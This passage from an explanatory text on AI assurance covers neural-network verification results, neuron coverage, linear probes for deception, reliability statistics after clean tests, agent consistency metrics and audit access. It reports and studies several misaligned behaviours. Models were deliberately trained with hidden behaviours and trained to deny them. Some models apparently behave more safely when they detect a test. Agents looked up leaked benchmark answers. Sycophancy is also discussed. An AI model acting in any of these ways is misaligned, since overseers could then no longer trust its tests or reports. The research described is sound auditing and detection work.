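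### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Research groups have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the question sets.

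| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
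| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The original attempts to verify the aircraft networks, which have 300 units each, took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question.

A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG16 questions and only 62 percent of the transformer questions. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear function than a plain ReLU network, and each kind needs its own approximation. The VGG16 result also covers only 18 questions, and some of them allowed only one pixel to change.

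The share of questions solved depends heavily on how the organizers and contributors chose them. For the transformers, the contributors removed every image that a simple method could verify and every image for which an attack found a counterexample. Another set shows how difficult ordinary questions are. It uses six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Given 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 5 percent of 60,000 questions about them. The competition used 60 of these questions, chosen to include many hard ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 63 percent of those. Even when the verifier finishes in time, the result isn't always a proof. One of the classifiers labels 83.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 66 percent as correct under every permitted change.

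Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, but eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 of these and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved questions and no penalties. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. Because the contributors had removed the images with known counterexamples, the competition can't show whether those extra proofs are right. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

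One set of verification questions is relevant to the replacement test for model-specific checks. It includes networks rewritten to have more unstable units while still computing the same functions. A property holds for both versions of a network or for neither, so a complete verifier with unlimited time would reach the same verdict on both. With a deadline, it may prove the property for one version and return "unknown" for the other. An "unknown" can therefore result from how a network is written, even when its behavior is faultless.

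### Exact checks for tree ensembles

Many forecasting models are ensembles that add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. A single tree's maximum output is the value of its highest leaf, but the sum of several trees' highest leaves can be a total that no input produces. Suppose one tree contributes 700 megawatts above 30 degrees and 500 otherwise, while another contributes 600 below 20 degrees and 450 otherwise. The highest leaves add up to 1,300 megawatts, but no day is both above 30 and below 20 degrees. The true maximum is 1,150 megawatts, which the model predicts for days above 30 degrees.

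An exact verifier looks for the combination of leaves, one from each tree, with the highest total among those whose conditions can all hold at once. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph expressed this search as a mixed-integer program in 2016 and showed that it is also hard in the worst case. Faster methods solve small groups of trees exactly and add up the results, which gives a valid upper bound that may exceed the true maximum.

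### Objections to verification

A verifier checks the property the user writes down, which may not be the one the user meant. Suppose the forecaster's software converts each temperature T to (T − 15)/10 before passing it to the network. To cover days between 30 and 35 degrees, an engineer must specify inputs from 1.5 to 2. If she enters 30 to 35 instead, the verifier will examine days between 315 and 365 degrees, and its proof will be valid but useless. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this mismatch between the user's terms and the network's numbers the embedding gap. It recommends that users state the conversion as part of the property, so that software can account for it.

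The gap is wider for language. The competition's sentence classifiers receive each sentence as 30 numbers. The contributors generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained them, to represent all the ways of saying the same thing. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but it does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

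Defenders can reply that tests also depend on a good specification, as the utility found with its limit on average error. A formal property at least gives reviewers something precise to criticize, and it can replace some tests. A new version of the competition's specification language can compare a network's outputs for two different inputs. The utility could use it to state that hotter summer weather must not lower the forecast, then try to prove this for every day in a range instead of testing it on recorded days. This reply works well for temperatures and megawatts but helps little with a requirement such as "the chatbot must not give harmful advice", which nobody knows how to express in numbers.

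Critics also object that the models people worry about most are far too large to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier limited to queries would have to try all of them in the worst case. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ texts that are ten items long. Access to the weights gives only limited help. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for individual attention layers in GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. These bounds limit how much a layer's attention can shift when its input changes slightly, but they don't establish what the model will write.

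Memory is a further obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units occupy about 4 gigabytes before verification starts. They divided the weights between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory on wide networks by 34 to 39 percent without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes, which this method doesn't divide, took up more memory than the weights.

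The objection holds for today's large language models, but many important models are small. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025), for example, verifies networks with three hidden layers of at most 250 units. The utility's forecaster could be a similar size. A company can also screen a large model's inputs with a small verified network, as suggested in the work on sentence classifiers. The proof then covers only the filter, so the company still needs other evidence about the large model.

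Finally, retraining changes the weights, so a proof about version 3.2 of the forecaster does not apply to version 3.3. The utility can rerun the verifier, which is practical when verification takes minutes, but the time can change sharply between versions because it depends on how many units become unstable. Some tools, including NNV, can also prove a property for every network whose weights stay within a stated distance of the original, though ordinary retraining may move them further than that. The utility should decide in advance whether to release version 3.3 if it is more accurate but the verifier returns "unknown", since releasing it would mean relying on tests again.

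### Neuron coverage

Engineers can also use a network's internals to judge their tests. Software developers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line that never runs. In 2017, "DeepXplore" proposed a similar measure for networks called neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

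With a threshold of zero, a single test of the spike network at x = 0.9 switches on all three units. Neuron coverage is then 100 percent, but the test has missed the spike. Adding a test at 0.1, where every unit is off, doesn't reveal it. A fault in an ordinary program often sits in a particular line, but a fault in a network can depend on the exact combination of many units' values, because almost every unit contributes to many outputs.

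Experiments on larger networks support the same conclusion. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated sets of test images with different levels of coverage. Sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, contained less natural images and produced a less balanced mix of predicted labels. A year earlier, Li and colleagues had argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that coverage-guided tools probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that coverage itself contributed little. High coverage is therefore poor evidence that a network works, though low coverage may still be a useful sign that a test set is too narrow.

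### Probes on language models

For language models too large to verify, a checker can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text or the answer from the model's activations. Activations are the numbers that the model's layers compute as it processes a text. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for studying neural networks in 2016.

Suppose a utility wants to know when its customer chatbot is giving false information. The checker collects true and false statements, runs the model on each, and records the activations *h* at one layer. She then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

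p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for false statements and close to 0 for true ones. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If h = (2, −1), w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5, then w·h + b = 2 and *p* is 0.88. The probe adds very little computation to each answer, so the utility can run it on all of them.

A high score shows that the activations resemble those of the false statements in the training data, but the resemblance may have a cause other than falsehood. If most of the false examples were about prices and most of the true ones about opening hours, the probe may have learned to recognize prices. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that a flexible probe can even learn labels assigned to words at random, and they recommended comparing a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on such a control. A checker can also alter the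 activations along the direction given by *w* and see whether the answers change. If they do, that is better evidence that the model uses the information, though only for the texts tested.

A probe is also tied to one set of weights. If someone reorders the units in a layer and adjusts the connections to match, the model gives the same answers, but the old probe multiplies its weights by the wrong activations. The checker would have to train a new probe, and may also have to do so after an ordinary update to the model.

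In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat responses as deceptive. At that threshold, it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses in their test data. Such a probe's usefulness depends on how common deception is. If 100 of a chatbot's 100,000 answers were deceptive, a probe with these error rates would catch at least 95 of them but also flag 999 honest ones, so roughly ten of every eleven flagged answers would be honest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered probes promising for monitoring, but not yet good enough to be a robust defense.

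## What passing tests says about reliability

Most of the evidence in an assurance case comes from tests that a system passed, but the people who rely on the system want to know how often it will fail. To estimate the failure rate from those tests, an assessor needs a little arithmetic and four premises: the tests reflect the operating conditions, they are independent of each other, the tester judges passes and failures correctly, and the deployed system is the one that was tested.

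### The limit after zero failures

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of inputs. If the premises hold, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent. A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, so the same claim needs about 47,000 tests in total.

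For a system that makes one decision a day, 30,000 tests would require 82 years of records. Even the utility's much weaker claim, that the demand forecaster misses the peak on at most 2 percent of days, is hard to establish. Version 3.2 missed on five of 365 test days, or 1.4 percent, but the upper limit on the miss rate is about 2.9 percent.

A system with a clean record may still have less than a 95 percent chance of meeting the requirement. For example, 100 vendors might each run 30,000 tests on their own system. If two of the systems fail once in a million inputs and the other 98 fail slightly more than once in 10,000, about five of the 98 will pass by luck, along with the two good ones. Most of the systems that pass then won't meet the requirement.

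### Four premises and their repairs

A system's failure rate depends on its environment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. If the forecaster misses on 1 percent of ordinary days and 20 percent of hot ones, it will miss on 1.6 percent of days in a test year when 3 percent of days are hot, but on 6.7 percent in a summer when 30 percent are. A tester can correct for this by measuring the failure rate in each condition and weighting it by how often she expects that condition. She can't do this for conditions missing from the tests, and the weights go out of date as conditions change. Sabotage is even harder to correct for, because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a dishonest developer can plant some flaws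 that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

Test results are not independent when errors come in runs, as they do during a heat wave. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the probability of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown. If that probability is 90 percent, failures come in runs of ten on average. For a given failure rate, there are then only a tenth as many separate runs for the tester to find, so the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean tests rises from 3/n to about 30/n. Spacing the tests further apart reduces the correlation but leaves the tester with fewer tests.

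Even well-known tests can have grading problems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, on two benchmarks. One was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. The answers to the other benchmark, GAIA, had leaked. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results page, agents could open a file containing the answers or look them up on public websites. A pass on GAIA might therefore show only that the agent had found the answers.

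If a grader overlooks half of all failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no recorded failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it always overlooks one type of failure, more tests won't reveal that type. People can recheck a sample of the passes, but the 3/n limit applies to their checks too. If they recheck 300 passes and agree with every one, up to 1 percent of all passes could still be hidden failures.

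The last premise fails whenever a vendor changes the system after testing. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Strictly, the count of clean tests restarts from zero after each change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry evidence over from an earlier version, but some of them rely on the assumption that the change was an improvement. That assumption is easier to defend for a one-line correction than for a retrained model.

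### Very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems whose failures could kill many people. The most quoted requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with one such system each would have about a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years, so the requirement is less extravagant than it sounds.

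They asked what an assessor should expect if she starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To show that it has an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, a tester would have to run it for a billion hours without a failure.

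Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. They considered a flight control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than 1.1 million years for a failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

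Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, could reach the same standard in 1.3 years of testing. The demand forecaster could also answer 30,000 queries in under an hour, but a query tests it only if someone knows the right answer, and the meters supply only one new daily peak a day. For many learned models, testing is limited by the number of cases with known answers rather than by computing time. A simulator can produce more cases, but then the reliability claim also depends on the simulator.

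A development method's track record and the use of redundant programs also provide limited evidence of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, she should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent. Redundancy helps less than it would if failures were independent, because the same inputs are difficult for different programs. Suppose two forecasters each fail on 10 percent of hot days and never otherwise, and one day in ten is hot. Each fails on 1 percent of days, so independent failures would coincide on 0.01 percent of days. But even if the forecasters have nothing in common except the weather, they fail together on 1 percent of hot days, which is 0.1 percent of all days.

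### Starting from prior confidence

Bayesian methods let an assessor combine test results with what she already believed. But with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact probability distribution used to represent that belief. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that choosing a distribution for convenience risks "dangerously unsound reasoning". Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". It then uses the distribution consistent with that statement that gives the most pessimistic result.

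In this example, the pessimistic choice puts the whole 80 percent at exactly 1 in 100,000. If the requirement is 1 in 10,000, it puts the other 20 percent just above that rate, where an unfit system is hardest to detect. With initial confidence θ in a rate of at most ε, and a required rate *p*, her confidence after *n* clean tests is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

| Initial confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
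|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high initial confidence could make road testing of self-driving cars feasible. It does reduce the amount of testing needed, but in the last row most of the confidence existed before testing. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong prior beliefs only if those beliefs have a scientific foundation, which is hard to provide for a newly trained model.

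A more modest use of the method is to plan a release in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes an approach in which safe operation on a small scale raises the confidence that justifies the next stage. The utility could use the forecaster for one district before trusting it with the whole city. If the forecaster proved unreliable, the utility would find out while only one district depended on it.

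### Weighting each part of the input space

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built operating conditions into a model of reliability for classifiers. They divide all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell *i*, they estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls there and the probability λᵢ that the classifier gets such an input wrong. The overall failure probability is

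λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

A classifier that warns of overloads might have three cells, far fewer than a real application:

| Cell | Share of days | Failure probability in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Hot | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| Very hot | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |

The total is 0.47 percent, and the rarest cell contributes most. An unweighted average of the three failure probabilities would be 7.4 percent.

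Dong and colleagues make the cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. In their worked example, the inputs are points in a square and belong to one of two classes. They used 62,500 cells, estimated each cell's frequency by smoothing the available data, and tested random points inside it to find its failure probability. Weighting the cells by frequency gave an overall failure probability of 0.49 percent. Weighting them equally would have given a lower figure, 0.30 percent, because most errors occur near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

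The classifier's error on ordinary test data was 1.8 percent, nearly four times the model's estimate. The two figures should be close, because both estimate the same probability if the data represent the operating conditions, as the model assumes. Chance could explain part of the gap if the test set was small. The treatment of cells without data may also explain some of it. Those cells have no labels, so the method takes the classifier's majority answer as correct, and a classifier that is wrong throughout such a cell gets a perfect score there.

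The stated uncertainty also looks too small. The formula for the 97.5 percent upper limit adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. With the reported variance of 0.000004, that gives a limit of 0.88 percent, but the paper reports 0.49 percent. Either the reported variances are standard deviations, or the limits are too low.

Images have too many pixels for anyone to examine every cell, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate frequencies from those, and test a random sample of cells. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognizes six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage, and on a wheeled robot that detects traffic signs. Training on adversarial inputs made the underwater vehicle's classifier more reliable by their measure. For the robot, the same kind of training cut average precision on test data from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the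 results suggested that it could reduce reliability. Robustness alone doesn't make a classifier reliable, since one that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust. In both cases the estimates stabilized as the sample of cells grew. This supports the calculation, but doesn't show whether the vehicles would fail as often as it predicts.

### Equal scores, different behavior

Weighting can't help when the test data don't show a difference between two models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns can depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights.

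Suppose the city and airport weather stations recorded the same temperature on every day in the utility's records. One model forecasts demand in megawatts as 700 + 15 × the city temperature, and another uses the same formula with the airport temperature. No test on those records can tell the models apart. Then a sea breeze keeps the airport at 30 degrees while the city reaches 36. The first model forecasts 1,240 megawatts and the second 1,150. If demand follows the city temperature, the second model's forecast is 90 megawatts too low.

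D'Amour and colleagues trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Within each field, the models differed only in choices such as the random seed and had about the same held-out scores. Stress tests then compared performance across subgroups, used data that differed from the training data in a known way, or changed individual inputs to see whether the output changed as it should. The models behaved differently on these tests in every field. This suggests that the data alone was not to blame, since the models should then all have shown the same weaknesses.

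The 3/n limit still holds despite underspecification, because it applies to one particular model under the conditions of the tests. But a clean record for version 3.2 is weaker evidence about a retrained version 3.3 than their equal average errors suggest, even if the vendor used the same data and code. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for any behavior that held-out data can't guarantee. They also found signs that ruling out the undesirable models need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

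### Average reliability and the worst case

All these failure rates are averages over operating conditions. A certificate covers every input in a stated set, so it rules out spikes there that random tests can miss, but it gives no failure rate outside the set. If a certificate proves that the overload classifier is correct throughout a region that contains 90 percent of days, the tester can concentrate on the other 10 percent. After 3,000 clean tests there, the failure rate in that part is at most 1 in 1,000, so the overall rate is at most 1 in 10,000, with a tenth of the tests she would otherwise need. However, most certificates for classifiers prove only that an answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

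A system can perform well on average and still fail seriously in specific situations. Suppose a company's driverless cars have covered 100 million miles with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they tend to drive into freeway construction zones, so a regulator bars them from freeways.

If one mile in 100,000 led past a freeway closure, the whole record would include only 1,000 such miles, and the cars could mishandle all of them with little effect on the average injury rate. That rate also leaves out dangerous behavior that happens to hurt nobody. The cars share software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in many. Passengers who switch to human drivers may well face more crashes on average, but an average over all roads doesn't show whether the cars are safer on freeways.

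### Measuring agents separately from their accuracy

A language-model agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 completed 94 percent of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of completing a task 20 times in a row, averaged over the tasks, was only 18 percent. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for average success, with 58 percent, but second for 20 successes in a row, with 47 percent. If its chance of success had been 58 percent on every task and its attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row in only about one of every 50,000 series. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, and a company could learn which ones to give to someone else.

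Agents are also inconsistent over shorter series of runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores drop by a factor of two to three when they must succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time.

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models five times on each task and calculated twelve metrics for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For a task on which an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of runs, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because every run has the same outcome. An agent that always succeeds on 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest therefore scores 1, while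 an agent that succeeds three times out of five on every task has the same accuracy but scores 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. On their results page, the most accurate agent had an accuracy of 80 percent and a reliability of 0.85, while the least accurate had 17 percent and 0.69. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The improvements look small partly because of the scale, since an agent that fails most of its tasks can still score well on consistency and robustness. The most accurate agent was 0.15 short of a perfect reliability score, about half the least accurate agent's shortfall of 0.31. The score also leaves out accuracy, so it is not the probability that an agent will do its job.

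The separate metrics are more informative. Most agents coped well with failed tools, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because an agent that is safe 99 percent of the time could do catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent.

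Consistency can be measured without an answer key. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents were correct 90 percent of the time in conditions where they chose nearly the same sequence of tools on every run, and 61 percent of the time in the others. The correlation between consistency and correctness was modest (0.32), and an agent can be consistently wrong.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a blog post on the study, that an agent doing high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 percent to make a separate reliability score unnecessary. Current benchmarks couldn't confirm that an agent had reached that accuracy. The study's two benchmarks together have 191 usable tasks, or 955 runs. If the runs were independent, a perfect score would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3 percent. But repeated runs of the same task aren't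 independent, and counting each task only once gives a limit of 1.6 percent.

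## What access to a model's internals adds, and who gets it

What an outside auditor can find depends partly on the access the developer grants. In early 2024, developers of the most advanced models let outside auditors do little more than query the models, and Casper and colleagues argued that this was too little for a rigorous audit. They reasoned that tests of behavior miss rare failures, that access to a model's internals allows stronger searches for those failures, and that a developer's documents help an auditor decide where to look.

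### The case for looking inside

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which ones matter and will tend to miss failures that nobody thought of. She also can't examine the parts of a system separately. Suppose the utility's customer chatbot refuses to reveal other customers' addresses. The refusal may come from the model or from a filter that checks its answers. If it comes from the filter, the model may reveal the addresses if someone connects it to an app that doesn't have the filter.

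An auditor who has a model's weights can search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and one backward pass through the network computes how a small change to each would affect the answer. Estimating the same thing from queries alone would take about 150,000 queries, repeated after every step of the search. For this reason, Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones. The advantage is smaller for text because words can't be changed by small amounts, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods are competitive against language models.

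An auditor with the weights can also run tests that have no black-box equivalent. She can train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove returns. She can also look for evidence that a failure won't occur. One example in the paper is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. Queries can reveal cases of sycophancy but can't rule it out. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal values whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to that claim. In practice the auditor can try only some classifiers, so their failure is weaker evidence.

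Documents are useful even to an auditor who doesn't inspect the model's internals. They can show her what the developer has already tested, so she can focus on something else. Researchers who read through widely used training datasets found hateful and abusive content that others had overlooked. Records can also show whether the developer knew about a fault and how it responded, which she couldn't learn by querying the model.

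Casper and colleagues conclude that audits requiring more scrutiny need more access. With unlimited time, an auditor who has the weights can't do worse than one limited to queries, because she can run all the same tests. But audits have deadlines, and time spent interpreting internal values leaves less time for running queries. Whether white-box access improves an audit with a fixed budget is therefore an empirical question.

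### Objections and safeguards

Critics can reply that users are affected only by what a system does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes black-box access the minimum because the answers to queries show how the actual system behaves, and it leaves open whether anything stronger is needed. Querying works for the inputs an auditor has tried, provided the system behaves the same way outside the test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models, warns that some models can tell a test from real use and behave more safely in the test, and it concludes that outside evaluators need white-box access. Apollo has an interest in the matter, and three of Casper's co-authors worked there, but the problem it describes would weaken any purely behavioral test.

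Tools that use a model's internals can also mislead, as feature attributions and probes do when people read too much into them. Casper and colleagues recommend attacks that alter a model's internal values directly, because some faults are easier to find that way and a model that withstands them has passed a harder test. But an auditor may push the values into a state that no input produces. She would then report a fault that no user could trigger, and the developer might spend weeks repairing it.

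The most practical objection concerns leaks. A stolen model would cost its developer trade secrets and might help criminals. Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, maintained that there would "always be better methods" of checking a system than access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They suggest several ways to keep the weights on the developer's servers:

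- An auditor can run white-box methods through an interface that returns results but not the weights.
- She can develop her tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.
- She can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites.

Contracts and penalties for disclosure would discourage an auditor from revealing what she remembers afterward. The interface is the hardest of these safeguards to design, because some internal values that look harmless would let someone reconstruct the weights. Someone also has to settle disputes when a developer refuses a request as unsafe.

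Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, since a developer that sees the questions can train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust evaluators' independence or results unless evaluators have privacy. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe a Google DeepMind pilot of a technical remedy that uses cryptographically secure environments to make tests of proprietary models more trustworthy.

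### An experiment with 56 altered models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on models with known faults. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring a particular country. Half of the models learned the behavior from sample conversations, and the other half from documents that described it. All were also trained not to admit to the behavior when asked, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

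The auditor in this experiment was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another language model judged whether any was right. Each set-up had 16 runs on each model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behavior |
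|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A set of prepared test conversations | 30.9% |
| Three special ways of prompting, one at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Starting the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's internal values toward honesty | 22.3% |

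All but the last of these tools are black-box. The special prompting methods did not help the agent on their own, but they became useful when a helper model generated a varied batch of prompts and returned all the answers at once. Most of the improvement came on the models trained on documents, where the best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs. The improvement largely disappeared on models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger secrecy training.

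The five white-box tools read or altered the model's internal values. On document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On conversation-trained models, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. On the models with stronger secrecy training, tools that had helped with easier targets often made the agent worse. However, two white-box tools beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up accurate clues without helping the agent. The agent sometimes neglected the tool, couldn't tell which clues were useful or failed to turn them into a correct guess. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools.

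This is good evidence that white-box tools are not always better, but it tests only part of the case made by Casper and colleagues. None of the 13 set-ups included a gradient-based search for failures, further training of the model or access to the training data. Each document-trained model learned its behavior from 40,000 documents describing it, so an auditor who read a handful of them would probably have known the answer. Three of the white-box tools recorded the model's internal values only while it answered 50 generic questions, which may not trigger a behavior that appears only in special circumstances.

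The best black-box tools needed more than the customer chat window, which doesn't let users write the start of the model's reply or submit raw text. A contract that grants "black-box access" should therefore list the permitted kinds of query.

The best tool depended on the behavior. The prepared conversations revealed excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. For a behavior related to animal welfare, ordinary chat succeeded in 60 of 64 runs and the prepared conversations in only 37. An assessor who chose tools by overall score would have dropped the prepared conversations and missed much of the deference.

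### Why access is not evidence

In the experiment, agents with the same access to raw text succeeded in about 35 percent of runs without a helper model and 58 percent with one. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results. Access only permits a check, and the result is evidence for a claim to the extent that it would have been less probable if the claim were false.

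A short calculation shows how much a clean audit is worth by this standard. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a hidden behavior. Her audit would find it 58 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the probability falls to

0.2 × 0.42 / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) = 9.5 percent

With ordinary chat alone, which would find the behavior 35.5 percent of the time, the figure falls to 13.9 percent. Both figures are too favorable to the audit. All 56 models in the experiment had a hidden behavior, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have reported one in a model that had none. The agent could also make ten guesses, each of which a real assessor would have to investigate.

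An assessor therefore needs to measure her methods' detection rate by trying them on models with known faults and on models without them. She also needs a specific claim to test. If her contract excluded hot days, a week with full access to the forecaster's weights would give her no evidence about the requirement that matters most to the utility. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

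### Who gets in

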